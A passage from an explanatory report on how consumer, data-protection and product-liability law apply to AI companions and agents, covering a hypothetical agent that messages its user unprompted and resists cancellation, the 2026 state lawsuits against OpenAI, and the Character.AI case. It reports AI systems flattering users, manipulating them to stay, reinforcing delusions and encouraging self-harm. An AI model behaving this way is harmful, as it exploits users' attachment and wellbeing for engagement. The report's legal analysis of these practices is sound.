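General consumer law applies whether or not a product is a companion. Since 2005, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which the Digital Fairness Act would replace, has covered what companies do before, during and after a sale. When authorities judge whether a practice is aggressive, they consider any onerous or disproportionate barriers to ending a contract or switching to another product. The directive also bans persistent and unwanted solicitations by email and similar means.

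In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and a separate federal law requires companies that charge customers repeatedly online to offer a simple way to stop the charges. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their consent and made cancelling difficult.

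The table applies each rule to the example, on the assumption that the woman uses the agent for her private affairs.

| Rule | Asking how she feels, with no news | Resisting cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | No restriction | No restriction |
| New York's companion law | Probably exempt, and no restriction | No restriction |
| EU AI Act | Only if manipulative and likely to cause significant harm | Probably too little harm |
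| EU unfair practices directive | Possibly, if the messages are persistent and unwanted | Yes, if the barrier is disproportionate |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | Possibly, with an off switch as the remedy | Probably banned |
| China's draft rules | Depends on "emotional interaction" | Banned if the rules cover the agent |
| US consumer law | Only if deceptive or unfair | Probably unlawful if she has no simple way out |

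The results change if she uses the agent for her job, because EU consumer law protects only people acting outside their trade or profession. Neither the directive nor the proposed act would protect a freelancer who has the agent answer clients. An employer that buys 500 licences has to rely mainly on its contract. Much of agents' work therefore falls outside the European rules best suited to stopping these tactics.

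Data protection law fills part of the gap. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the woman can ask for a copy of her personal data even if she uses the agent for work. She can usually also get a portable copy of the data she supplied. This would probably include her corrections, but might not include notes on what the agent inferred about her.

### The suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, which encouraged people to trust it and spend more time with it. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged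 users to harm themselves or others. The states are suing under their consumer-protection laws and accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety. They want penalties, damages and court orders to change the product. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the models can be shown to be aligned with human values.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It said it wants rules for the entire industry, "not just one company" (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Florida had sued in June, and British Columbia, Canada, followed in September. The states have experience with this kind of case. Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, *Eight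 states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

The courts have not tested these allegations. The states can try to prove deception by comparing OpenAI's public statements with what it knew, but they need evidence about its design decisions to prove that it made ChatGPT agreeable in order to hold people's attention. Either side could cite the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released despite staff warnings but withdrew within days.

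### Whether a chatbot can be a defective product

Private plaintiffs have tried another route, product liability, which makes a company responsible for injuries its defective products cause. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims arising from defects in the app itself rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Other courts do not have to follow her ruling. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

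Conway's distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check, which is part of the app, but harder to apply to a companion that begs its user to stay. The plea is expression, but the training that made it likely is a design choice. A plaintiff would have a stronger case with records showing that the maker had rewarded the model in training for prolonging conversations.

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. Among other things, the FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, develop characters and test for harm. It issued the orders under its power to study industries, so they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. A study of agents would need different questions, such as how often users cancel and what they lose when they do.

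### The dispute over disclosure

One of the most common requirements in these laws is a notice that the chatbot is not human. De Freitas, who led the farewell experiments, and other researchers doubt the value of these notices because users already know they are talking to a machine. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accepts that people know this, but argues in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that they still begin to treat the chatbot as human, and that a reminder interrupts the growing attachment.

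The two sides mostly disagree about whether repeating a known fact can weaken an emotional response. The evidence tends to support De Freitas, because labelling advice as AI-generated did not make flattery less persuasive in experiments by Cheng and colleagues. But those experiments did not test reminders during a long relationship, which is Bores's concern.

The timing of the reminders may be a bigger weakness. Nobody in the four-week ChatGPT trial averaged as much as half an hour a day, so a reminder after three hours would rarely have appeared. New York's notice at the start of the day would reach such users, but probably long before the companion urged them to stay when they said goodbye.

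Notices could do more if they told people something new. The woman in the example already knows that her agent is a machine, but she may not know that it wrote to her only because she had been away for three days, or that she can take her 214 corrections with her when she leaves.
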